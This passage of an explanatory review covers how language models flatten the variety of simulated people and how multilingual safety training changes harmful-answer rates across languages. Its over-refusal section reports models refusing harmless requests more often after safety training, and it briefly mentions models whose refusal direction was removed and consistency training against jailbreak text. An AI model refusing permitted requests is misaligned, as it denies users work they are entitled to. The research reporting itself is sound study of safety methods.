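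Embeddings are an imperfect measure of variety. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that a similarity score means little without a reference for how alike the answers should be. A metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief score as fairly similar just because they share a language, topic, length and tone. Comparing groups on the same prompts mostly avoids that problem, but the embedding model might itself place texts about minorities closer together. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) measured variety without embeddings, by prompting GPT-4 for single words or phrases. The difference between groups changed greatly with the situation and the wording of the prompt. Lower variety for minorities therefore seems common in short stories, but it isn't a fixed property of the models.

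The evidence that models vary less than people is stronger. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, put open-ended questions to 3,200 people in the United States and to four models, including GPT-4. The models answered as members of 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. With 100 answers per group and question, the models' answers were less varied than people's for almost every group and on almost every measure. When sorted onto a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three points. The models' answers were also less varied when they answered as men or as White people, so the study shows a general loss of variety rather than one specific to minorities.

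### Variety is not inconsistency

These studies measure variety, which is how much answers differ from one simulated person to the next under the same wording. Self-consistency is whether the answer for one person, or to one question, stays the same when the prompt is repeated or reworded. A good simulation of a country would have high levels of both.

The two kinds of variation are easy to confuse because resampling can produce either. When a prompt names only a group, as in the study by Lee and colleagues, each run represents a different person, so differences between runs are desirable.

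Suppose a tester asks three models for ten portraits of someone from Malawi, first with "Describe a person from Malawi" and then with "Introduce someone who lives in Malawi". To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every portrait is of either a farmer or a nurse, and that half the real population are farmers and half are nurses.

| | Model D | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 10 farmers | 10 farmers | 5 farmers, 5 nurses |
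| Second wording | 10 farmers | 10 nurses | 5 farmers, 5 nurses |
| Variance between runs | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Variance between wordings | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Model E gives ten near-identical portraits under each wording, but the portraits differ between the two wordings, so it has no resampling spread and the largest possible rewording spread. A tester who used only the first wording could not tell E from D and would report both as stable. Someone who pooled the two wordings could not tell E from F and would report both as varied, although only F represents the population reliably.

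GPT-4o behaves somewhat like model E. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 pairings of an American survey question with a description of a respondent, and ran each pairing 50 times. In 57% of the pairings, all 50 answers were the same. The entropy of the answers averaged 9% of its maximum. Randomly varying the phrasing of the question, the order of the options and the position of the description in the prompt raised entropy by a further 26% of the maximum. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening of the prompt hardly affected it. Most of the variation therefore came from the wording and format rather than sampling.

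Some of that variation was useful, because mixing the wordings brought the pooled answers closer to the real survey results. The gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans also followed the real gap more closely. The experiment by Jang and colleagues shows that answers can be uniform and still be sensitive to wording. But it did not compare well-represented groups with underrepresented ones, so it does not show whether this sensitivity is greater where data is scarce.

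### Before and after post-training

Comparing base models with their post-trained versions helps to show where variety is lost. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three pairs of open models, which answered 59 economic questions in free text as Americans of various political, religious and income groups. Post-training made answers within each group more alike but exaggerated the differences between groups. The post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times more similar in their two-word sequences, even at a high temperature of 1.5. Differences between groups grew from about 70% of their real size in the base models to about twice their real size in the post-trained ones.

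*SimBench* (2025) reports that base models tended to predict human answers better than instruction-tuned models on questions that divide people, and worse on questions where people agree.

The loss of variety also depends on the task. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight post-trained models 1,144 detailed personas. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, chose the middle option on 84% of personality questionnaire items, but used a wider range of answers on moral questions than any other model. Longer descriptions do not always restore variety. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that simulated people became more alike as their descriptions gained attributes.

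In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) followed one model through post-training and compared countries at each stage. The model read descriptions, each about 60 words long, of World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries and predicted their answers to six survey questions. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the real answers.

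| Stage | Accuracy | Ratio, five Western countries | Ratio, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The gap between the two groups of countries opened at supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages barely changed it. When Ziaei trained the DPO version further on survey answers, accuracy rose to 57.9%, but the ratio for Nigeria was only 0.11. Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, this version predicted "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. The model appears to have given the answer its training favours instead of reflecting the respondents' answers.

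A ratio below 1 is not always an error, because a short description doesn't fully determine a person's answers, so the best single guess for each person will vary less than the real answers do. Ziaei estimates that an ideal predictor would have a ratio of about 0.31. After the survey training, the ratios for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya fell below even that. Noise probably inflated the base model's ratio of 1.2, since its predictions were further from the real answers on average than the fine-tuned version's.

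The gap between countries may also partly reflect how much their people agree. After the survey training, the model correctly predicted 67% of Ethiopian and 68% of Indonesian answers, compared with 53% to 59% in the Western countries. High accuracy suggests that many respondents there gave the same answer. A model that narrows its predictions towards the most common answer equally in every country will still lose more of the spread where one answer dominates. Kenya does not fit this explanation, because its ratio is low even though the model's accuracy there was only 52%. Models from the Qwen 3.5 9B family showed almost no gap between the groups of countries, so the effect also depends on the model.

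### What could cause the uniformity

Stereotypes in the training text would make portraits uniform but stable, since the same stereotype should appear however a user words the request. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. For several groups, the models' answers were closer to what outsiders imagined a member would say than to what members said. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. But if stereotypes learned in pretraining made the answers more uniform, they should also narrow a base model's answers, and Ziaei's base model had no gap between countries. Stereotypes might still determine which portrait remains when post-training narrows the range.

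Wang and colleagues also blame the standard training objective, which they say rewards the more likely output. The arithmetic does not support this. If 70% of the texts in some context say one thing and 30% another, a model that gives the first a probability q has an average loss of

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7, not at q = 1. The objective therefore teaches a model to reproduce the mixture, provided it can tell the contexts apart.

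Narrowing during post-training is a better explanation, and it predicts both uniformity and instability. Suppose a base model portrays a farmer 55% of the time under one wording and 45% under another. If post-training multiplies the log-odds by 20, these rates become 98% and 2%. The total variance stays at 0.25, but the share due to wording rises from 1% to 93%. Repeated runs of either prompt now give nearly the same answer, but changing the wording almost always changes that answer.

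Jang and colleagues found direct evidence of such sharpening, though their tests asked models to imitate a coin toss or another stated distribution rather than people. They took the difference between the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, then added varying amounts of it to the base model. As they added more, the probability of the most likely answer rose, from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen 2.5. In OLMo 2, the answers moved further from the requested distribution at each stage of post-training. Further pretraining on code did not have this effect.

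Preference training alone does not explain this uniformity. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B also imitated the distributions less well than its base model, and its developers describe it as having had supervised fine-tuning without RLHF. In Ziaei's results, supervised fine-tuning removed about half of the spread and DPO restored a little. GPT-4o also seems to have retained its knowledge of public opinion. When Jang and colleagues asked it to state the percentages for each survey answer, its error was less than half that of the simulated respondents.

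Sharpening doesn't explain why some groups lose more variety than others unless it is stronger for those groups. Lee and Jeon looked for this in the probabilities of individual tokens. Entropy did not differ significantly between men and women in any of the six models, and it was lower for Black characters in only two. This is evidence against stronger sharpening, but it isn't conclusive, because a model can tell the same story every time and still be just as uncertain about which of two synonyms to use.

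The remaining explanation, too few examples, also predicts both faults, but the instability would appear between retrained models. Suppose a model's portraits copy n people drawn at random from a population with variance σ². On average,

variance among one model's portraits = (1 − 1/n)σ²

variance between the averages of models trained on different samples = σ²/n.

The variance within a model's portraits and the variance between models always add up to σ². With five examples, a model's portraits have 20% less variance than the population, and differences between models account for that 20%. A developer would see portraits that were too uniform and could not predict which portraits the next model would produce.

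But the number of examples is unlikely to be the whole cause. In this calculation, a model that learns from 100 examples loses only 1% of the variance. Nigeria's ratio of 0.11 is a ratio of standard deviations, so the model kept only about 1% of the variance. That would mean it had learned from only about one Nigerian. Ziaei suggests that people outside the West are less represented in the training data but did not measure this. Lee and colleagues propose a direct test: train two otherwise identical models, one of them on text that covers the groups equally. The test would need to word each request in several ways, because more varied portraits under one wording would not show that the model had also become less sensitive to wording.

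## What targeted training data would repair

A developer who finds too many harmful answers in one language can add training data aimed at that language. If the model's only fault is that it refuses harmful requests too rarely, raising its refusal rate towards 100% will also make its answers more consistent. If the model is also more sensitive to wording in that language, the same training could raise the average refusal rate without reducing that sensitivity. Nearly all the studies of such training report only averages, usually from a single training run, so they are much better evidence about the model's average behaviour than about how much that behaviour varies.

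### Training in English alone

The simplest remedy needs no data in the target language. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained multilingual base models with DPO on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They sampled 25 continuations of each test prompt in 17 languages. For mGPT (1.3 billion parameters), the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over five training seeds.

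Li and colleagues traced the effect to neurons that respond to toxic prompts and promote toxic words in many languages. Training in English suppressed these neurons, so toxicity fell in the other languages too, though least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The drop was larger in languages where the model was better at matching sentences with their English translations.

A shift of the centre is enough to explain the result, even though counting the worst of 25 samples looks like a measure of spread. If every prompt had the same chance of a toxic continuation on each try, a fall in that chance from 2.5% to 0.16% would produce the same result.

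Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, concluded that training in English alone is not enough to teach models to refuse harmful prompts. Their dataset, RefusEU, contains harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started from two Llama models whose refusal direction other developers had removed, and trained each with DPO on different mixtures of languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after training. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

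| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All but English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Multilingual data clearly helped the larger model. Its rate in Slovenian was 19.8% after training on English alone and 1.5% after training on all 12 languages. The full set also had twelve times as many pairs as the English set, but quantity probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because training on the six high-resource languages, with six times as many pairs as English, still left the rate at 11.1%. Training on all 12 languages lowered average scores on a multilingual exam of general knowledge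 by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

For the smaller model, the paper's text says that the full set worked best, but its table shows that English alone did better on average (2.5% against 3.5%). With one training run per mixture, a difference of that size could be due to chance. After English-only training, this model replied in German to only 45% of German prompts and in Slovak to only 23% of Slovak ones, so a Slovak speaker might get a refusal in a language they can't read.

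The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. English training cut the 70B model's average rate of harmful answers from 68% to 5%, a larger fall in log-odds than the fall in mGPT's toxicity. The remaining harmful answers were concentrated in a few languages. The tasks also differ, because a model can avoid toxic text by suppressing certain words but must recognise what the user is asking for before it can refuse. On the toxicity benchmark that Li and colleagues used, English training gave the 8B model a lower average rate (1.0%) than training on all 12 languages (2.2%). Li and colleagues also had more than eight times as many English pairs as the other study.

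The Llama models had received safety training before their refusal direction was removed, so the new training may have partly restored old behaviour. Transfer could be weaker in a model that had never learned to refuse in Slovenian.

Choosing which parts of the model to train may also help. *One Anchor for All* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, updated only the neurons that matter for safety in several languages. Training these neurons on English data gave better safety across ten languages than conventional fine-tuning.

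### A few examples in the target language

Older work on text classifiers shows that a handful of examples in a language can improve accuracy in that language. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Crosslingual Transfer*, fine-tuned multilingual BERT on a large English dataset, then on one to eight examples per category in another language, repeating the second step with 40 different sets of examples. For Russian news topics, accuracy rose from 72.3% with no Russian examples to an average of 77.4% with one per topic and 81.9% with eight. The standard deviation between sets fell from 4.3 points with one example per topic to 1.2 with eight.

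Accuracy depended more on the choice of examples than on the random seed. Changing only the seed moved accuracy by 1 to 2 points, while changing only the single example per category moved it by about 6 points for German product reviews and 10 for Spanish news.

A few examples therefore moved the centre in the right direction but made the result depend on which examples the developer picked. More examples usually reduced that dependence, as in the earlier calculation, where copies trained on fresh examples differed most when each had only one. There were exceptions, such as Japanese news, where the standard deviation rose from 1.6 points with one example per topic to 2.4 with four. This variation is between the models that different training examples would produce, not between different wordings within a single model.

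Zhao and colleagues also found that the models tended to rely on superficial word cues in the new language. Examples helped most with classifying news by topic, where a few keywords are often enough, and much less with deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In Swahili, eight examples per category raised accuracy on that second task only from 48.1% to 51.0%. If safety examples worked the same way, a model might learn to refuse Hausa prompts containing the usual word for "bomb" but still answer prompts that describe one without using that word. Its average safety score would improve, but its behaviour could become more sensitive to wording.

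Comparable experiments on chat models are scarce. RefusEU comes closest, because Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately, with the same number of pairs for each. In seven of the eleven languages other than English, the model gave harmful answers more often after training in that language than after training in English. In Latvian, for example, the rate was 8.1% after Latvian training and 6.2% after English training.

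Data quality may be part of the reason. A researcher reviewed 100 pairs per language and found that the answer training was meant to discourage was dangerous in 93 of the English pairs but only 63 of the Latvian ones. Data quality can't be the whole reason, because the French pairs were no better than the Latvian ones, yet French training worked well in French. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a Hindi project in which 40,000 filtered translations did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

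These comparisons don't show how many examples a language needs. To find out, a developer could train separate models on 10, 100 and 1,000 Hausa examples, using several samples of each size, and test each model repeatedly on several wordings of each prompt.

### Local content and translated content

For *Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) built preference data about 11 cultures to add the local content that translated data lacks. They report that the rate of harmful answers from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters fell from 71.96% to 3.07%, but the first figure comes from questions specific to each culture and the second from questions common to all of them. The rate fell from 72.0% to 2.4% on the culture-specific questions and from 17.7% to 3.1% on the common ones.

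Those results came from training with ORPO, a form of preference training that combines ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty on the odds of the rejected answer. Good data evidently also needed a suitable training method. With the same data, DPO lowered Mistral's rate on the culture-specific questions only to 38.7%, and it made Microsoft's Phi worse, raising its rate from 35.6% to 56.4%.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about local values than its name suggests. Two Llama models wrote the preferred answers and Mistral wrote the harmful ones. Where both answers were safe, GPT-4 chose between them. Many of the questions invite hostile generalisations about a group, which a model should handle carefully in any country, so learning to handle them is different from learning a norm on which cultures disagree. Banerjee and colleagues report averages by culture and topic, which show a large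 shift of the centre but not whether answers became less sensitive to wording.

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, compared local and generic content more directly. They replaced the harmful words in English prompts with labelled gaps, translated the templates, and filled the gaps with generic harmful terms, harmless terms, or local names and institutions. Across 12 languages, with the rest of the wording unchanged, the local versions got harmful answers from the Apertus 8B model 13.1% of the time and the generic versions 11.2%. For a larger Olmo model, the rates were 13.3% for the local versions and 14.0% for the generic ones.

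However, the two versions exposed different weaknesses. Of the requests that succeeded in either version, fewer than half succeeded in both. Some of this difference is probably not cultural, because 60% to 100% of unsafe answers came from templates that worked with some terms and failed with others. Comparing two sets of generic terms would show how much of it is cultural. Either way, training on one version of each request would leave many failures unrepaired.

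Sometimes the cultural content is already in the data, but the model uses it poorly. Sahu and colleagues tested two ways of using their tags with Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. First, they further trained an already fine-tuned version on the 15% of a dataset that their tags marked as cultural. Accuracy on NormAd, a test of social norms in different countries, rose by only 0.2 points, and accuracy in mathematics fell by 5 points.

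The second method, fine-tuning the base model on the whole dataset with tags attached to the prompts and answers, worked better. Compared with training on the same data without tags, it raised accuracy on NormAd from 65.4% to 73.4%, and on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 41.3% to 47.3%. Accuracy on BLEnD, which tests knowledge of everyday life in different places, fell by 1 point. This makes sense, since a tag can help a model tell contexts apart but can't supply facts that the data lacks.

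The tags also recorded subject, task, place and language, so the experiment doesn't show that the cultural tag was responsible. The main results are again average accuracies. A tag naming the country a question concerns might reduce variation between wordings, but testing that would require asking each question in several ways.

### Training for consistency

Another approach is to train the model to treat equivalent prompts alike, without supplying the right answer for each one. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, did this for translations. They took the model's activation at the end of a prompt in each of m languages, passed it through a linear map and scaled the result to length 1. The m vectors form the columns of a matrix. Its singular values s₁, s₂, …, from largest to smallest, measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular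 directions. The consistency loss is

L = −log[exp(s₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)],

where τ is a constant. The loss is lowest when all the vectors lie along one line.

If the vectors for two languages have cosine similarity c, the singular values are √(1 + |c|) and √(1 − |c|). With τ set to 1, the loss is 0.69 when the vectors are at right angles, 0.47 when c is 0.5, and 0.22 when they point in the same direction or in opposite directions, though translations are unlikely to start out opposite. Training adds this loss, multiplied by a weight, to an ordinary loss such as DPO's. The added loss requires translated prompts but no translated answers.

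The table shows the percentage of safe answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Agreement is the share of language pairs in which the answers to a prompt are both safe or both unsafe. SDRRL is an earlier method that trains a model on its own answers in well-resourced languages and on translations of those answers.

| Training | English | Swahili | Kurdish | Average of ten languages | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
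| None | 93 | 6 | 12 | 60 | 0.50 |
| DPO | 99 | 7 | 17 | 66 | 0.54 |
| DPO with consistency loss | 99 | 93 | 97 | 96 | 0.97 |
| SDRRL | 57 | 64 | 61 | 70 | 0.84 |

Adding the consistency loss to DPO reduced the standard deviation between languages from 35 points to 3. Bu and colleagues describe this as more stable alignment, but this figure measures the gap between languages. In Swahili, the share of safe answers rose from 7.2% to 92.8%. That moved the centre almost as far as possible, but the total variance, p(1 − p), is 0.067 at both values, so the limit on how much repeated answers can vary did not change.

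Agreement between languages can rise because safety falls. After SDRRL training, the languages agreed more partly because English safety had fallen from 93% to 57%. If answers in two languages are independent, a model that refuses 95% of harmful prompts in both has an agreement of 0.905, the same as a model that refuses only 5% in both.

The result therefore depends on which language's behaviour the others copy. *MPO* (2025) trains a model so that the difference in reward between safe and unsafe answers in every language matches the difference in a dominant language. When Arabic, Bengali or Swahili supplied the target instead, safety did not improve meaningfully. English is not always a good target either. Chinese worked better for Qwen 2.5. *CM-Align*, by Zhang, Liang and colleagues, points out that poor English answers can mislead training in other languages.

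Training a model to copy its answers from the language in which it behaves best is sensible for refusing to help make a bomb, but for social norms it can move answers away from local opinion. Suppose people in one country would advise an employee to contradict their manager openly only 10% of the time, while a model gives this advice 90% of the time in English and 50% of the time in the local language. If consistency training raises the local figure to 90%, expected agreement with English rises from 50% to 82%, and the variance of the local answers falls from 0.25 to 0.09. A developer who looked only at agreement or variance would count this as a success, even though the squared distance from local opinion rises from 0.16 to 0.64.

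Aligning translations also doesn't directly address differences in wording within one language. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used a related method for such differences, training a model to respond to a prompt containing a leading question or jailbreak text as it responds to the same prompt without that text. The model's own answer to the plain prompt is the target, so the method can preserve any mistake in that answer.

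Such training may not carry over to other kinds of rewording. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to ignore users' stated opinions and tested it on ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions. The entropy of its answers across paraphrases was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as for a control model. This is one of the few direct measurements of how much answers vary across paraphrases before and after a remedy, and it shows no improvement. A developer who wants consistent answers across Hausa paraphrases probably has to include Hausa paraphrases in the training. *Position* (2026) argues for self-consistency as a training objective and describes how to train on paraphrases in general, but warns that consistency training can also increase sycophancy.

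### Over-refusal and other costs

A model that refuses every request is perfectly safe and consistent, so safety training also has to be judged by how the model treats harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues trained several models on data in 44 languages, using both harmful and harmless versions of the same templates. Each cell in the table gives percentages for the original chat model, the fine-tuned model, and the model after both fine-tuning and DPO, in that order. The first two columns are averages over 60 languages.

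| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | School mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3 / 3.0 / 1.4 | 10.3 / 13.4 / 6.3 | 63.3 / 50.3 / 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9 / 1.7 / 2.0 | 4.5 / 14.1 / 5.3 | 84.0 / 67.9 / 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5 / 4.3 / 2.9 | 2.7 / 28.4 / 19.8 | 83.0 / 75.6 / 76.2 |

Changes in log-odds show whether a model learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or just to refuse more. Over the whole of Olmo's training, the log-odds of a safe answer to a harmful request and of refusing a harmless request both rose by 2.2, as they would if the model had simply become more cautious. The corresponding changes were 2.2 and 0.2 for Llama and 2.1 and −0.5 for Apertus, so these two models did become better at telling the requests apart.

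The over-refusal figures are probably too high. Native or fluent speakers agreed with 91% of the labels on harmful prompts but only 65% of those on harmless ones, often because a prompt labelled harmless still seemed harmful. Many of the refusals after fine-tuning were also partial or hedged. The loss in mathematics is harder to dismiss, though Neuwinger and colleagues think the general instruction data they mixed in may have contributed to it.

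Bu and colleagues checked for side effects with multiple-choice exams, which wouldn't reveal whether a model that gives safe answers to 97% of harmful prompts in Kurdish also refuses harmless Kurdish requests. To show that training has repaired alignment in a language, researchers need to test the model on harmless requests in that language.

Such tests need native speakers, who are in short supply. Neuwinger and colleagues' human study covered 11 languages, with one or two raters in each. In the RefusEU review, a researcher read machine translations into English. That may be enough to check whether an answer explains how to commit fraud, but not to judge whether advice to a Lithuanian family is appropriate. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method that improved safety in ten languages after training on four and needed no answers written in the target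 languages. This reduces the need for writers, but someone still has to decide what a good answer is wherever local norms differ.

More post-training is also unlikely to repair poor comprehension. Shen and colleagues' reward model stayed near chance in Hausa and Igbo despite balanced training data, and Lemofouet and colleagues list uneven pretraining among the main causes of weak safety in low-resource languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that their 8B models gave more fluent and correct answers in lower-resource languages when the request was translated into English and the reply translated back. Translation can work around weak comprehension, but it may lose local meaning.

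### Choosing examples where the model fails

With little data to spare, a developer would want to spend it on the requests that go wrong. Neuwinger and colleagues' DPO stage does this in a way that bears directly on spread. The fine-tuned model answered each harmful training prompt three times, and a prompt produced a training pair only if the answers included both a refusal and an unsafe reply. If every answer is one or the other and the model refuses with probability p, the chance of getting both is

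1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p),

which is three times the variance between repeated runs. A prompt refused half the time has a 75% chance of producing a pair, and one refused 98% of the time has a 6% chance. The method therefore concentrates on the prompts with the most resampling spread. Whether it reduced that spread is unknown, because the tests afterwards used one greedy answer per prompt.

The same rule excludes the most consistent failures. If a model answers a harmful Swahili prompt every time, it never produces the refusal needed for a pair. Selecting prompts by failure rate would include these cases, and the prompt-specific gaps that Zhang and colleagues estimated would help identify those where the model fails in Swahili but not in English.

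Rewording deserves the same attention. Neuwinger and colleagues tested existing models with a main translation and two paraphrases of each template. For the 70B version of Apertus, the paraphrases raised the rate of harmful answers by 12.2 points in Yoruba, 7.4 in Czech, 3.3 in Swahili and 1.6 in English. The increase was larger in Czech than in Swahili, which has less data, so sensitivity to wording doesn't simply follow the amount of data in a language. A developer would have to measure it before deciding where to add paraphrases.

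Selecting failures also makes it easy to overestimate the benefit of training on them. Model B from the earlier example refuses each harmful prompt 90% of the time, so about nine in ten of its failures from a single pass would disappear on the next run even if the training did nothing. A fair test needs new prompts, or enough runs before training to estimate how often the model failed on the old ones.
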